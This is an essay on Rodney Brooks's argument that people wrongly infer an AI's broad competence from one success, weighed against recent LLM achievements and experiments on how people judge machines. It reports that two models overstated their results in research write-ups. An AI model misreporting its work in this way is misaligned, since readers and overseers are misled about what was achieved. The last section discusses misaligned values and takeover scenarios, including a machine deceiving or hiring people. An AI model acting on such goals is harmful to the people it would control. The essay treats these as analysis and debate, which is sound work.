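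Only experiments on people can establish how far they overestimate LLMs, since users can misjudge an LLM even when its results are spectacular. The claims about narrowness and reasoning are about the machines, so they can be tested with the machines' results but not with users' foolishness.

### Code and proofs

In the 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He was answering people who expected AI to start improving itself, and his claim was a fair description of AI in 2017.

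By September 2026 Anthropic's LLM, Claude, was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That share measures the amount of code, and engineers still direct and review the work. But LLMs can now follow code better than a first-month student, because a system that could not follow one page of code would break a large body of software as it added to it, and reviewers could not fix that many errors.

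The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is a harder test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a proof in Lean is a kind of program. A single invalid step would have made the check fail. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

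In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". There was a person in the loop, as one would expect from Brooks's second law of AI, but Claude kept going after Alpöge could no longer keep up.

Earlier mathematicians contributed too, since they posed the problem and built the theory around it. The astrophysicist Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, makes this point about OpenAI's results of September and October. People gave the machines both the problems and the history of work on them. He still calls the results an achievement, "full stop". The point is correct, but it doesn't separate Claude from a human mathematician, who also inherits old problems and reads what others have tried. People do still choose the problem.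 Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it.

Brooks wrote in 2024 that LLMs don't reason "by any reasonable definition", and that they don't do what people do when they reason. The second claim may well be true, since nobody has shown that Claude gets from one line of a proof to the next as a mathematician would. But one reasonable definition of reasoning is getting from premises to a conclusion by steps that follow, and finding a proof that passes a machine check is about as clear an example as there could be.

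Lean's checking explains why people can rely on the proof, but not how it was found. A defender of Brooks might still give Lean the credit, arguing that the LLM produces plausible lines, as it always did, and the checker rejects the bad ones. But a checker accepts every valid step, including the useless ones, so something other than Lean has to choose well among the valid steps. If a proof had only a hundred steps, with ten valid choices at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ valid sequences, and nearly all of them would fail to prove the theorem.

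The checker also bears on two claims Brooks made in 2023. He expected that boxing a model in tightly enough to make it reliable would severely limit its creativity. Lean is a very tight box, since it rejects every invalid step, but it doesn't limit how surprising the valid ones can be. Brooks also expected originality to come from some other engine. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers could do new things with them. Brooks's claim might still hold if reinforcement learning counts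 as the other engine, but it would then cover only models without that training, and people no longer mean those models when they talk about the abilities of an LLM.

His practical objection was that people who credit LLMs with reasoning will predict badly. Mathematics is a fair test of this. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) reports that it became clear in the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in the subject. Someone who believed in 2024 that LLMs were reasoning, only differently, could have predicted this, while someone who believed they could not reason at all would have had no reason to expect it.

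### From narrow to uneven

Brooks's 2017 yardstick was part of an argument about AI systems that build better AI systems, and models have done much worse at that task. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. It reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that both had failed, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

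This is only one task, and a severe one. The human method was selected from known successes, so the comparison leaves out researchers who tried to improve training and failed. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have managed 2%. Even so, the low scores are surprising given the models' code and proofs, because among people, an excellent programmer who is also good at mathematics would be the obvious person to hire for research on training methods.

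The write-ups fit Brooks's argument even more closely, because both models overstated their results. A person who can write a competent research report can usually tell whether the experiment worked, so a reader who had only the models' reports would have overrated the research. Brooks described this gap between sounding like an answer and being one in 2023, and here it appeared in systems far more capable than the one in the smaller-car example.

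The abilities of LLMs are uneven rather than narrow. "Narrow" suited a labelling system that could not take questions, but a single LLM can now write software, explain tenancy law and discuss photographs. It performs very well at some tasks and poorly at others, and its weaknesses are not where anyone would expect them based on human abilities.

Brooks's argument doesn't require LLMs to be narrow, however. Its fourth step is that a machine's success at one task is poor evidence of how it will do at neighboring tasks, and this holds if performance is uneven and the drops are common and hard to predict. The drops may be partly predictable. A computer can check a proof line by line or run a program to see whether it works, so developers can give a model huge numbers of such problems and reward the right answers. Each new training method, by contrast, takes an expensive experiment to evaluate.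 If this is the main reason for the difference in performance, asking how easily a computer can check the work would help someone guess what an LLM can do next, though it wouldn't help them guess what else the stranger who knows the buses can do.

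## Do experiments and critics bear the argument out?

Brooks backed his argument with everyday examples rather than experiments. Since 2024, economists and computer scientists have run some relevant experiments, though they were studying trust in AI and did not set out to test his argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has responded to Brooks by name, but about AI catastrophe rather than how people judge machines.

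### How people judge machines

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. Participants made 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks. When the questions were paired at random, they usually left their estimate unchanged. A statistical model fitted to the judgements suggests that they generalised much as people would about another person. A wrong answer about chemistry would probably change their confidence about metabolism, but a right answer about a sitcom would not affect their confidence about arithmetic.

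When a machine succeeds at one task, people expect it to succeed at certain others, though not at everything. LLMs often don't meet these expectations. Llama-2 70B, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked one soccer player's position correctly but lost track of another's in an almost identical puzzle.

Vafa and colleagues scored the estimates against what eight LLMs actually did:

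score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the estimated confidence that the LLM will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much a wrong answer matters. With α at 1, GPT-4 scored best of the eight. With α at 99, which suits somebody who will use an LLM only when 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored worst. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes matter a lot. But when the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 gets 0.379 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, gets 0.392. With α so large, nearly all of the score comes from questions the LLM gets wrong, and on those the estimated confidence averaged a little over 60% for both models. A gap of one or two percentage points is weak evidence for the conclusion.

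Brooks's argument also assumes that people are better at judging each other than at judging machines. Vafa and colleagues checked this in a small side experiment on chemistry and logic questions, without telling participants which answers came from people. The more confident participants were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person did. This relation was much less clear for LLMs. The experiment is the most direct test of this assumption, but the human answers came from only 15 people.

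*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) measured how far people apply their expectations of human performance to AI. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, against 67% for people, and how hard people found a problem had no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved it. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people found harder. For each percentage point by which a problem was harder for people, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by 0.32 points, when the right adjustment was about zero. They lowered their estimate of a person's chances by 0.65 points. They seem to have known that ChatGPT was different, but they still adjusted for difficulty about half as much as they did for a person.

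Inferring competence from performance can make people too pessimistic about AI as well as too optimistic. Participants lowered their estimates of an AI's ability more when it failed on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more when it succeeded on a hard problem than on an easy one. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents answers from a parenting chatbot called Dewey. All the answers were equally useless, but some were close to the question, such as telling a parent who asked which car seat to buy where to install one, while others were odd, such as recommending baby food. Of those who saw the near misses, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the odd answers. Dewey was in fact highly accurate, so the inference Brooks describes put people off a good product.

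Participants in another experiment were less likely to overuse an AI when it seemed less human. They made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When the researchers called it a black box, only 15% did. The researchers had chosen the success rates to tempt people into overusing the AI, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use.

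Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would expect this result. They argue that the written-out reasoning many chatbots display makes them look like human thinkers, which encourages people to infer broad competence from one narrow success, a "fallacy of composition". In their example, a doctor whose program detects pneumonia on chest scans might then trust it with rarer diseases. This is almost exactly Brooks's argument, though they don't cite him and report no experiment. Researchers can make the mistake too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when an LLM's answers resemble people's in one study, its users may expect the same in related studies.

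One experiment went partly against the pattern. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward for a success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But it was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones. The effect on bids may have been weak partly because everyone saw a summary of the tool's results, and people who know that a tool got seven out of ten have less need to guess from a single attempt.

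A teacher of academic writing does discuss Brooks by name, and accepts his argument, in Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*. A good paragraph used to show that a student had read the book and could do much else. The inference from performance to competence still works for people, but now that ChatGPT can write the paragraph, a teacher can no longer be sure whose performance it is. The blogger therefore wants to see only work that students have written offline.

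### Whether abilities go together in machines

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. Every ten points of extra confidence at the end of one task predicted three or four more points at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That is true only if success at one task doesn't help predict success at another, but across AI models it helps quite a lot.

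Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of general capability, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker second pattern, in which models that are good at agentic tasks, where they act over many steps, are worse at vision and perhaps at mathematics. The number of separate abilities is still in dispute. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three with another from the same year that found one.

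None of this settles what Brooks's observer wants to know, which is whether the model that has just done one task can do the next. As Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out, "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to how many there are. Some invented scores show the difference:

| | Word problems | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
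| Average person | 60% | 95% |
| Model A | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 20% |
| Model C | 88% | 32% |
| Model D | 90% | 30% |
| Model E | 92% | 28% |

Across the five models, the rank correlation is 0.6, close to Epoch AI's figure. This means that a model that beats the others at one task tends to beat them at another, but they may all be bad at the second task. Somebody who saw Model E beat most people at word problems, and judged it as they would a person, would expect it to read nearly every clock, but it misreads 72% of them.

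The correlation also depends on the older models, A and B. Among C, D and E, the best at word problems is the worst at clocks. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own figures, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

A single model can be uneven even within one subject. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, so a model may answer one prompt correctly and then make a confident mistake on a similar one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why ordinary exams miss the holes. Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

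They make this exact. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually hold, right or wrong. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if:

for every f in F, if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets all the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. An LLM's interpretation may lie outside F, the set of human interpretations, so it can pass the same questions and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They don't cite Brooks, but their definition shows why his inference would work for people but not for machines.

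"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test in which seven LLMs defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined. They failed about 40% of the time when producing an example, and as often when editing one. When judging whether an example was genuine, they were wrong about 28% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

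Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people, which is the weak point of their study. They show failures that no person who understood the concept would make, but some of their tasks are hard. For example, experts labelled Reddit posts for psychological biases, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about whether a post shows it. The failure rate for people who gave correct definitions might be well above zero.

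The models are also old; the newest came out in early 2025. Some later work suggests that stronger models are more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single inferred belief predicted the choices of highly capable LLMs well in three areas, but predicted those of weaker LLMs much less well. That study tested choices rather than the use of concepts, so it doesn't show that the gaps in concept use have closed. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) still found a difference in kind between people and LLMs. People who met an invented verb could use it in new sentence patterns without knowing what it meant, but the LLMs could do this only when they could draw an analogy with the meaning of other verbs.

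### What would count as competence

A critic could object that no machine will ever count as competent in Brooks's sense, because he can always name another task it should be able to do. Researchers could meet this objection by fixing the list of tasks in advance. They could take several hundred people who can describe a photograph, find out which other tasks at least nine in ten of them can do, and test the machine on fifty of those tasks, chosen at random. A machine that described photographs as well as people do would be competent in Brooks's sense if it passed 48 of the fifty, but not if it passed only ten.

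That makes the idea testable, but only as a list of further tasks. It would also mean that a machine without hands is not competent at describing photographs. Keystones don't avoid the problem, because somebody would have to know how machines misunderstand things before choosing the right questions for them.

For Chomsky, competence is knowledge of a language, and tiredness, distraction or limited memory can keep speakers from showing it. English grammar allows "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but most people lose track of it when they hear it. With a pencil and some time they can work it out, which shows that they know the rules. In Chomsky's sense, then, people can be more competent than their performance suggests.

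The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines in a 2020 *PNAS* article, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Image classifiers were notorious for labeling patterns that look like static to people as objects. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed set of labels, with no option for "nothing there." When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou made people choose from the same labels, the people often picked the one the classifier had picked. Firestone concluded that a fair comparison has to put people and machines under similar constraints, and that a machine's failure may come from the test rather than from a missing ability.

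This is consistent with Brooks's warning against reading too much into success, but it counts against some of what he says about failure. In the 2017 essay, he wrote that image-labelling systems had no idea what a person is, or that parks are usually outside. He was probably right, given how little their training could teach them, but their failure to answer such questions doesn't prove it, because they had no way to take questions. AlphaZero couldn't explain its moves either, yet researchers found ideas inside it that grandmasters could use, so it had considerable chess competence in Chomsky's sense, though little in Brooks's.

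*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite mistakes. Some people take fluent language as proof of a humanlike mind, while others think an LLM's next-word prediction and lack of a body prove that it understands nothing. Brooks has done much to expose the first mistake, but in 2023 he came close to making the second.

### From the argument to catastrophe

In 2015 Brooks wrote that fears of AI systems conquering people or making them irrelevant were "not even remotely well grounded". He compared them to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives would arrive soon. Two years later he wrote that confusing performance with competence distorts predictions about artificial general intelligence, the Singularity (the idea that AI will improve itself beyond anything people can foresee), and powerful machines whose values differ from ours.

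Brooks has a good answer to anyone who fears an AI takeover because a program won at Go. But removing that one reason for fear doesn't give people a reason to feel safe. Most people who worry about catastrophe are worried about machines that nobody has built yet, which may not be limited to narrow tasks.

Brooks makes a stronger claim about misaligned values. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into paper clips. Brooks replied that such a program could never exist, because anything clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. Russell quotes this in *Human Compatible* (2019) and answers that a machine can understand a harm without caring about it. If the people who set its goal left out something they value, the machine may know that its plan hurts people and still have no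 reason to stop.

Russell is right about this, and Brooks's claim is also hard to reconcile with his own argument. He infers that a machine able to subvert a society would also understand what that does to people. Those abilities go together in humans, but Brooks tells others not to infer one ability from another in machines. He could reply that nobody can manipulate people without understanding them, so the second ability is part of the first. That is plausible, but the machine would then understand people well and, as Russell says, still need not care about them.

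People may misjudge a machine's values much as they misjudge its abilities. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants with more experience of AI predicted no better.

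He and colleagues show that this can make a better-aligned machine more harmful. In a simplified version of their model, b is the gap between the machine's choice and the one the user wants. A user who delegates the decision loses b², but a user who assumes the gap is half as large expects to lose only (b/2)². Suppose that a user who decides alone loses 1. With a gap of 3, the user expects to lose 2.25 by delegating, so decides alone and loses 1. If engineers reduce the gap to 1.8, the user expects to lose only 0.81, so delegates and loses 3.24. Brooks's argument is therefore a reason to worry about alignment when it is extended from abilities to values.

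Serious harm doesn't always require a humanlike range of abilities. Smallpox has no understanding at all, and it killed hundreds of millions of people. A program that could find and exploit flaws in the software of hospitals and power stations could do enormous damage even if it couldn't describe a photograph or cross a cluttered room. Taking lasting control of the world would be different, because somebody or something would have to keep the power stations running afterwards. Brooks's argument is most relevant to that scenario, though a machine could make up for some of the abilities it lacked by hiring or deceiving people.

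Brooks has another argument against sudden catastrophe, which doesn't depend on the distinction between performance and competence. He writes that long before any machine wants to get rid of us, there will be less capable and merely belligerent ones, and before those "the really grumpy machines", so people will have time to adapt. This assumes that people will recognise a dangerous machine from its early versions. They may not, judging by the parents who gave up on Dewey after a few odd answers. A machine that makes silly mistakes looks incompetent, and people could easily conclude that it is also harmless.
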